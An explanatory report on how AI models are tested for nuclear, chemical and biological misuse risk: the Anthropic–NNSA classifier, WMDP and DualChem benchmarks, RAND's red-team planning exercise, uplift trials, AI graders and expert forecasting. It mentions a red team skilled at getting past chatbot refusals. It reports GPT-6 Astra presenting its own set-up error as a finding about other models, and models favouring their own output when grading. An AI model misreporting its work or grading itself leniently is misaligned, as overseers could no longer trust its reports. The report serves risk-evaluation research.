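A company can hire a virologist, but expertise in nuclear weapons is harder to get because the people who know most about them aren't free to discuss what they know. The US Atomic Energy Act keeps information on weapon design secret unless the government releases it. Nobody can acquire or use full expertise in the subject without a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information, granted after a background check.

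An engineer who sees a number in a model's answer about a weapon can't tell whether it is a harmless guess or matches a secret value. Asking a weapons scientist doesn't help, since confirming the number would give the secret away. A list of good test questions could also reveal something, because it would show which details matter. The people who ask the questions and read the answers therefore need clearances and a secure place to work.

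Anthropic accordingly partnered in February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet that April and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found.

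Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations of its own. The NNSA does the testing and gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic has to trust a summary of how its own product behaves.

After a year of testing, the two organisations began building a safeguard, which Anthropic described in August 2025. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and benign, much as a spam filter sorts email.

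The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier with invented prompts. Anthropic generated the test cases from examples the NNSA supplied, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. Anthropic considered reconciling the confidentiality requirements of a security agency and a private company harder than the technical work.

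The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and labeled the other 5.2% benign. It flagged no benign prompts, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) originally reported that benign prompts had been labeled harmful, and was later corrected.

Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the 5.2% miss rate multiplied by the share of test prompts that were harmful. That share must have been about 73%, leaving only around 80 benign prompts. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign conversations in general, it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none in a sample of 80.

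A small error rate matters here because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 95 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged conversations would be harmful. A statistician would notice this problem, which a weapons scientist might well miss.

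The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic, flagging some conversations that only discussed news from the Middle East. A second program, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running.

This is a company's account of its own safeguard, but the division of labour is convincing, since neither side could have built the classifier alone. The invented test prompts were based on the NNSA's own examples, so they measure how well the classifier follows the NNSA's guidance. Even with more prompts of this kind, the test could not reveal what the agency left out because it was too secret to share.

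### What became of the partnership in 2026

On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration told all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Agencies had six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

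It is unclear whether the NNSA still tests Claude, because the NNSA belongs to the Energy Department and the outcome of that department's review does not appear to be public. The later news concerns other parts of the government. Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026) reports that a judge sided with Anthropic against the military on 27 August, and that the Commerce Secretary signalled a few days later that relations were improving. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic as a military contractor on 25 September.

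Anthropic's recent documents don't show whether the NNSA's testing for nuclear risks has stopped. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report introduces three threat models, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. None of these is nuclear, and the risk summary in the September system card has no nuclear entry either. But Anthropic never published the NNSA's results, so their absence from these documents is weak evidence that the testing has stopped.

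A dispute about military contracts threatened the only testing for nuclear risks that Anthropic had. Without the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), engineers can keep running the classifier, but they can't tell whether its list of indicators needs a new entry.

The industry can also draw on nuclear expertise through the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by large AI developers that works with outside researchers and practitioners in nuclear security, non-proliferation and disarmament. Under its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum releases material only after domain experts have reviewed it, in case publication helps an attacker. After a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with a group of national security professionals, Murphy argued in *Two Black Boxes* that nuclear policymakers and AI developers urgently need to understand more of each other's work.

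### Power grids, persuasion and intent

The effect of breaking into a power company's control computer depends on how much power is flowing at the time, how the automatic protection reacts and whether crews can take over by hand. Operators generally run a grid so that it can lose any one large line or generator and keep going, so an intrusion does not necessarily cause a blackout. In December 2015 hackers cut off roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the power companies restored supply within hours, largely because staff worked the switches manually. A more automated company with fewer crews might have taken much longer after the same intrusion. A test that ends when an AI agent reaches the control system measures the agent's hacking ability, but not whether a blackout would follow or how long it would last.

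Tests of persuasion also measure something different from the harm. An engineer can build a chatbot experiment and record whether people's stated opinions have changed by the end. An election depends on what people do weeks later, after they have talked to friends and seen other campaigns. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8% of participants change their opinion, a quarter of those still hold the new one a month later, and one in ten of these acts on it. The chatbot has then changed the behaviour of 0.2% of participants, a fortieth of the share who changed their opinion at first. Social scientists know how to follow up with participants and record their actions instead of their ratings. They would also ask whether paid volunteers in a chat window resemble voters.

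The hardest judgment for an outsider is probably whether a given group would try. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, requires evaluators to specify the actor, what that actor already has, and which bottleneck the model removes. The actor matters because the same answer from a model might be worthless to a state laboratory that already knows it, or to a lone amateur who can't get the materials, but it might matter a great deal to a small group with a trained chemist and some money.

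Criminologists and scholars of terrorism can say which kinds of group have tried such things before, and why most don't. Whether a particular group is trying now is a matter for intelligence services, which keep most of their evidence secret. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, it acknowledged that, partly because of restrictions on access to information, it had a limited understanding of the threat actors, the capabilities they would need, and how those capabilities translate into real-world risk.

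DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, has a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. The agency and the developers both employ many people with computing skills, but the agency can add knowledge of foreign adversaries that developers have no lawful way to collect.

### Writing the questions once

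Specialists could meet much of this need by writing the questions and answer key once, and engineers could then run the test on every new model. Under the EU's rules, evaluation teams should have domain knowledge, and expert-written questions look like an efficient way to supply it. Virologists and chemists are scarce, and this approach would free them for other work between releases.

Developers already test models with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions written by domain experts and checked by at least two experts from different organisations. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers used standard testing software to run the chemistry questions. The models they compared scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, where random guessing would give 25%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for 1,273 of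 WMDP's biology questions and 408 of its chemistry questions. The model under test scored 78.1% in biology and 64.6% in chemistry, the lowest of four models in both subjects.

Anyone could download the other three models. Engineers could therefore conclude, without a chemist's help, that on this measure the new model added nothing to what was already available. For a model that trails others on the market, that may be most of what an assessor needs to know.

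The test is much less informative about the model with the highest score. The *Beam* report warns that the scores reflect knowledge on a forced-choice test and do not directly establish a difference in ability to misuse chemistry. The scores also do not show whether a model would give harmful help in a conversation.

DualChem is a newer test designed to be closer to real use. Scale AI built it with the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced models. It came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject. The test has 600 realistic questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed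 them.

Scale ran DualChem on about 30 models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Engineers can produce such figures from an answer key. Scale also compared the models' views of how serious each question was with the experts' views, and found significant differences. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway. These results are a reason not to let a model rate new questions in place of a chemist. (Scale sells testing and has said it could build similar tests in other fields, so it has an interest in the approach. Even so, its head of policy, Max Fenkell, thinks the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.)

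Questions also go out of date. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, although a set of harder tasks still separates one model from another. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on a single scale. In its simplest form,

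chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

where e is about 2.718. Take two models with abilities of 3 and 4. On a question of difficulty 0 they have a 95% and a 98% chance of answering correctly, so the question hardly distinguishes them. On a question of difficulty 3.5 the chances are 38% and 62%. As models improve, more and more of the old questions behave like the first one, and somebody has to write harder ones. Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers think are the ones relevant to real-world risk.

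Models may also learn a test's questions during training if the test is widely distributed, which is why Scale has withheld DualChem's data. A secret test stays useful for longer, but outside specialists can't check it for mistakes.

Long free-text answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones, and developers often use another AI model to judge them. According to *SciHazard* (2026), automated judges lack expertise in technical subjects and rely on superficial features of the wording, so their scores differ significantly from the real risk. The paper proposes an automated method that looks up relevant information before scoring an answer. It shows that this method agrees with experts' labels more closely than other methods do, so expert judgment is still the standard for assessing automated judges.

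Mistakes in a test's answer key can go unnoticed for several generations of models. Anthropic has used an automated test of whether a model can design viral DNA that would get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order, but it now plans to drop the test. The scoring can pass designs that would not produce a working virus and exclude approaches that might be valid. An engineer could have run the test correctly every time and still reported a misleading number, because the fault was in the biology behind the scoring.

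The largest gap is the risks that nobody thought to test for. A test written for chatbots has no tasks for an agent that searches databases and runs biology software by itself, and Anthropic now has separate tests for that. Engineers can see from the scores when a test has become too easy and ask the specialists to write a harder one, but they can't tell from the scores that the test leaves out a new route to harm.

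## Does the make-up of a team change what it finds?

Specialists who help design a test might think of a route to harm that its scores would never reveal. Researchers could check this by giving the same job to teams with different backgrounds, but few have tried. The closest to such an experiment is an exercise by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the US, in which teams planned a fictional attack and experts scored the plans. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*.

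RAND tested whether chatbots improved the teams' plans. It also varied who was on the teams and concluded that team make-up mattered more than the chatbots.

### Fifteen teams and eight adjudicators

RAND and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific provided 45 researchers, who worked in teams of three. Twelve of the 15 teams were mixed. RAND suggested that each mixed team have a strategist, at least one person with experience in biology and one with experience of language models. It wrote four scenarios, each with a different fictional attacker, and assigned three mixed teams to each. For each scenario, one team had only the internet. The other two also had a chatbot, model A for one and model B for the other. RAND did not name the models, which dated from the summer of 2023. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on their team's plan.

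Three more teams worked on the third scenario, all with a chatbot. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. The other team knew language models very well, including how to get past a chatbot's refusals, but had no background in biology or operations. RAND added this team partway through, after seeing some mixed teams struggle to get useful answers.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans. Six of the eight had doctorates, and the group included a retired senior military officer and a member of a campus police department. A score of 1 meant that a plan had catastrophic flaws, and 9 meant it was flawless. The biologists scored the biology and the security experts scored the operation. RAND combined the two with a geometric mean:

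overall score = √(biology score × operations score)

One mixed team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. RAND took the square root of the product, √(1.25 × 4.50), which gave an overall score of 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have given 2.88. It chose this formula because an attack needs both the biology and the operation to work, so a clever operation shouldn't make up for biology that fails. Even a flawless operation (9) with hopeless biology (1) would score only 3, which is in the range RAND called untenable.

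The security experts gave the same plan the third-highest operations score of the 15, while the biologists thought it close to the worst possible. A panel from either field alone would have badly misjudged it, which is a good reason to include both.

The adjudicators scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the person who had given the lowest score explained it first, followed by the person who had given the highest. The others added any new points, and then everyone submitted a final score. If only one person has noticed a flaw, this order lets them explain it before the majority settles the matter.

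Scores fell by more than 0.50 on average during this process. RAND doesn't explain the drop. One plausible reason is that a serious flaw is hard to ignore once a specialist has explained it, and an overlooked strength rarely makes up for it.

RAND described the changes as modest and said the adjudicators had mostly agreed from the start. It suggested that future panels could save time by discussing only the plans on which their scores differ widely. But this would miss cases where everyone gives a similar score because nobody has yet heard from the one person who understands the problem.

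Narrower tasks need fewer adjudicators. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compares RAND's exercise with one that OpenAI ran at about the same time. OpenAI asked individuals to find specific pieces of information for a single scenario, so one or two people could mark 100 responses. The marking was also cruder, because someone who missed an early step got no credit for the later ones, even if they were all correct.

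### The scores

The table gives the results for the scenario that all three kinds of team worked on.

| Team | Access | Biology | Operations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Internet only | 4.25 | 3.00 | 3.57 |
| Mixed | Internet and model A | 1.25 | 4.50 | 2.37 |
| Mixed | Internet and model B | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Operational | Internet and model A | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| Operational | Internet and model B | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
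| Language-model | Internet and model B | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.24 |

(One figure in the fifth row must be wrong, since scores of 3.00 and 1.25 combine to 1.94. That team came last of the 15 with either total.)

Across all four scenarios, the mixed teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without one. The p-value was 0.64, so a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance. RAND estimated that its sample was large enough to detect a change of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams. The operational teams did much worse than most of the mixed teams and the language-model team did much better, so Mouton and colleagues concluded that scores varied more with team composition than with access to a model.

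Scores varied a great deal from team to team, but it is less clear that the members' fields of expertise were the reason. Mixed teams on the same scenario differed by 1.2 to 1.9 points, although RAND had recommended the same mix of skills for each. The language-model team beat the mixed team that had the same chatbot by 2.0 points, which is only slightly more. There were only one or two teams of each unusual kind, so nobody can separate the effect of a background from the effect of three particular people. For instance, one mixed team on another scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise, and RAND thought this might be connected to its low scores.

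The separate scores for biology and operations don't match the teams' expertise either. The mixed team with model A was supposed to include a biologist, yet it scored lower on biology than both operational teams. An operational team got the lowest operations score in the exercise. RAND found that the mixed team had concentrated on operations and based them on mistaken biological assumptions. If the team had a biologist, that person's knowledge either wasn't used in the plan or was the wrong kind. Having a specialist on a team is evidently not enough unless they check the work that depends on their expertise.

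### Why did the language-model team do best?

The team of language-model experts had no biologist but got the highest overall score of all 15 teams. This result counts against the view that domain expertise is indispensable, and people who want to leave risk assessment to those from computing could cite it.

This result should be discounted somewhat because it comes from a single team, which started and finished later than the others. Only two biologists and two security experts scored its plan, and they never held the formal discussion that lowered the other scores. Subtracting the average drop of 0.50 would reduce the team's score to 4.74, putting it second overall, behind a mixed team that scored 5.11 on a scenario with easier biology. It would still be well ahead of the best mixed team on its own scenario, which scored 3.57. Closing that gap would have taken a drop of 1.67 points, more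 than three times the average. The lack of formal discussion is therefore a better explanation for the team's first place than for its high score.

RAND reviewed the team's chat logs, interviewed its members, and found that their skill at getting past refusals had not affected the outcome. They earned their biology score mainly by reading the academic literature carefully and interpreting it well, and they didn't depend on the chatbot for the central parts of the operation. The result therefore provides little evidence about the value of expertise in language models. It suggests that capable people willing to read for many hours can learn enough of an unfamiliar field to outperform a team that nominally has a specialist.

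However, someone who has learned enough to write a plan may not know enough to judge it. The team's biology score of 5.50 still meant flaws that needed attention, and it took biologists to find them. Similarly, RAND's three authors could design the exercise and analyse the results, but they brought in biologists to play attackers and score the plans. Their own doctorates are in aeronautical engineering, political science and social statistics.

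Who is on a red team also affects what an assessment concludes about the model. When RAND found no benefit from chatbots, it first suggested that its participants might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers. If a weak team gets nothing useful out of a dangerous model, the assessors may wrongly report that the model is safe. Walsh points out that two plans can get the same score but fail for quite different reasons. An attacker with other skills might be able to fix only one of them.

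### Novices with better models

The chatbots of 2023 refused many questions and gave unreliable answers. A team without a biologist could now ask a far better model, several generations newer. Later uplift studies give some idea of how much this would help, though their participants attempt biological tasks rather than assess AI systems.

Anthropic's 2024 trial with Claude 3 involved 30 experts and found no significant uplift, according to a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Two laboratory studies in 2025 had eight and ten participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for samples that were too small, a lack of control groups, and methods too different to compare. Two larger studies, both using models from 2025, came out in February 2026 and seem at first to contradict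 each other.

In the first, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer-based tasks. Some had access to several leading models and others had only the internet. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. (The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times.)

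On a virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On questions about human pathogens, AI raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts still scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet but not AI, so these figures don't show how well experts would do with AI.

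Forty-seven of the novices had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program in Python, so they are a fair stand-in for the engineers on an assessment team. On one coding task with a biological purpose, those with AI scored 77.8% and those without it scored 16.7%. On a virology design task, the models gave no advantage: those with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they think this meant participants only had to read the right source, not find it. The comparison isn't clean, because participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section and the models sometimes refused to help. RAND's language-model team had also got its results from the literature. Both cases suggest that a model may sometimes help mainly by finding material that a careful reader could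 have used unaided.

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five standard tasks without human guidance. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and participants with AI tended to get further through the steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

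The two results are compatible if AI supplies knowledge more readily than practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, interprets them similarly, and tacit knowledge would explain part of the gap. But part of the problem in the laboratory trial was poor information. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and participants with AI requested the right ones about as often as those without it. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

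An assessor mostly reads and judges text, so the computer-based study is the better guide to what AI could do for an assessment team. It suggests that an engineer with a good model could answer many questions that once needed a biologist. Models have improved since then. On what appears to be the same virology test, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored about twice as high as the novices did with 2025 models.

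Novices find it harder to tell when the model is wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. AI therefore improved people's judgment of their own answers, but that judgment was still poor. Most participants with AI tried to check what it told them, yet they often scored lower than the models did alone, which suggests that they sometimes rejected correct answers. An engineer on an assessment team would face the same difficulty, with no answer key to show which answers were wrong.

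Some training in the field may help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that people with basic university biology will benefit more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. It also predicts that experts in neighbouring fields will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. This is plausible, and it fits the crop-disease exercise, in which general microbiologists with a model did nearly as well as plant specialists. The laboratory trial does not support it, however. In the one task with enough successes to check, prior experience in biology made no detectable difference to how much AI helped. The trial was a weak test, because most of the participants were close to being beginners.

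The newest uplift trials still involve specialists, even when all the participants are novices. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Two outside specialists in the virus wrote and weighted the scoring criteria with a testing firm's own experts. Novices with Beam scored lower than those with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

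### Models as graders

Specialists are expensive, and much of their work on an assessment is marking answers. If a model could do the marking, a team might need a biologist only to write the questions.

In a later RAND report, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write procedures for common laboratory techniques and had an automated grader score them against a marking scheme. The results are encouraging. In preliminary checks, the grader did as well as human experts, though the researchers call for a more rigorous study before anyone relies on this. The result also depends on the marking scheme, which lists what a good answer contains. A grader that can match an answer to this list may not notice a dangerous idea that the list leaves out. *SciHazard* found that automated judges rely on superficial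 features of the wording, which is a reason to expect them to be less reliable when answers no longer resemble those the scheme was written for.

An AI grader may also be biased towards its own work or that of a closely related model. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 models for bias towards their own output. Greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse, so a team can't count on a better model to solve the problem.

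The research group Epoch AI found the same tendency when it gave six recent models tasks that its staff do regularly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of model capabilities. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

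If a model favours its own output, the direction of the error in an AI risk assessment depends on what the model is grading. If it overrates its own answers to questions about weapons, the assessors will overstate the danger, which is the safer mistake. If it reviews a risk analysis that it drafted, it may approve an argument that a specialist would reject. Using a different developer's model as the reviewer should reduce this bias, though two models can make the same mistake if they learned from similar sources.

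In an earlier round of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, rather than a fault in its own set-up. An assessor who made this mistake with a dangerous model would understate its abilities. This was also an error in machine learning, so AI can't yet reliably fill a gap in computing expertise either.

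Epoch found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgment. Results from other fields are similar. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but that the models mostly failed to choose better questions. In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents that tried to invent a machine learning technique achieved at most 15% of the improvement that human researchers had obtained with theirs. Neither test concerned weapons or security, but choosing which route to harm to investigate takes a similar kind of judgment, which a marking scheme can't supply.

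AI can now do some of a missing specialist's work. It can answer many of the factual questions a team would have asked a biologist, and it can probably grade routine answers using a biologist's marking scheme. Nobody has shown that a team without a biologist can use AI to find out which of the AI's confident answers are wrong, or what the team has forgotten to test. These studies didn't compare whole assessment teams with and without specialists using the models of late 2026, so lacking a specialist could matter less than they suggest.

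For now, it is sensible to let a model do most of the marking and have a specialist recheck a random sample. Suppose a model marks 1,000 answers and a virologist rechecks 50. If the model marks 10% of answers wrongly, the virologist has only about a 0.5% chance of seeing no mistakes. If it marks 2% wrongly, that chance is 36%. A few days of a specialist's time can expose a bad grader, but a fairly good one may still mark 20 answers wrongly without anyone noticing. If a dangerous answer is likely to be unusual, the specialist should also choose some answers to recheck, because a random sample will probably miss it.

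## Are specialists good judges of how likely harm is?

A virologist can often tell whether a written procedure would work, but laboratory work gives little practice at estimating the chance that somebody will carry it out next year.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly credentialed analysts disagreed so deeply about the cold war that he wondered what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Later research identified "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, reviews this research and notes that even subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own field. It adds that a superforecaster's skill in one field does not necessarily carry over to another. Superforecasters may therefore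 not be good judges of AI security risks either.

Some of the specialists' mistakes are basic. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help criminals who use ransomware. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. One expert seems to have ignored the starting value the researchers supplied and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same estimate whether the AI could do easy tasks or hard ones. More knowledge of ransomware probably wouldn't have prevented these two errors, but an hour's training in estimation might have.

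A good forecaster is well calibrated, which means that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and catastrophes are too rare to provide them. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would have a 97% chance if the first is right and an 86% chance if the second is, so they would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Researchers therefore score people on shorter-term questions about more ordinary events, and hope that the results indicate how well they judge rare ones.

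### Forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has run most of the comparisons between specialists and superforecasters. In 2022 it brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers so far.

Overall, experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as the superforecasters. On AI, the experts were more accurate but still did badly. They gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters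 2.3%.

This doesn't show that the experts had better judgment in general, because expecting rapid progress makes forecasts more accurate in some fields and less in others. The experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, but this time their optimism made their forecasts worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50.

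Two other results are useful to anyone setting up an assessment panel. Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary.)

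In the tournament, the correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views of long-term risk was close to zero for every risk. Short-term accuracy therefore did not show whose view of long-term risk to trust, although that had been the main hope for the tournament.

That leaves no way to settle very large disagreements. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse without recovery. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, gave 0.12%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the 170-fold gap is not typical of experts and superforecasters in general.

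Experts' and superforecasters' estimates now look much closer, at least on less extreme events. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys both groups through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's report on a survey in May and June 2026, gives the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 as 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. One reason may be that superforecasters have changed their views more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the ratings of panellists who judged AI's likely importance on a ten-level scale in both 2025 and 2026. Superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 and experts by 0.20.

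Both groups still underestimate the speed of progress. In the same survey, they predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median prediction in both groups was about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured an Anthropic model at just over three hours.

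These studies also use the term "expert" loosely. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people working in industry and 97 research staff at think tanks. Few of them are likely to have had hands-on knowledge of the harms they were asked to forecast.

Surveying only experts can produce alarming numbers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. At 10% each, 18 independent risks would give a 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, chance of at least one catastrophe. The risks overlap, so the answers imply a lower total, but most of the panel probably wouldn't have agreed to anything near 85% if asked directly. The full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), acknowledges that these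 experts have no proven forecasting record and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. It reasonably argues for using them anyway because generalists couldn't tell 24 technical risks apart.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

At least one study has directly tested specialists' judgment in biology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the 2025 trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI. The table shows the share of novices each group expected to complete all three core tasks. The last column subtracts the median forecast without AI from the median with AI, so it only approximates how much a typical member of each group expected AI to help.

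| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, although they know the most about this work, and the biosecurity experts' estimates fell in between. But most of the virologists' error was in the first column, where they greatly overestimated how well beginners would do with only the internet and no AI. This may be because people who have done a task hundreds of times forget how hard it was to learn.

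Assessing the harm AI adds depends on estimating how much it raises the success rate, and the two groups were about equally wrong about that increase. The superforecasters did worse in relative terms, because they expected AI to double the success rate, while the virologists expected it to raise the rate by a third.

The samples were small, and none of the differences between groups reached statistical significance. Parry and colleagues also checked the order of the groups by repeatedly drawing new samples from their data, and it held in just over 75% of cases, which is suggestive but no more. A better sign that the virologists really were less accurate comes from a ranking of all 77 people on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy had nothing to do with group, there would be only about a 1.5% chance of finding no virologists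 among them. (The researchers tried several cut-offs before settling on 15, so this figure flatters the result somewhat.)

### From the laboratory to an epidemic

The same 77 people estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

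Learning the trial's results didn't change the estimates much overall. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The range narrowed considerably, but the participants had also seen one another's forecasts, and people can converge on a wrong answer.

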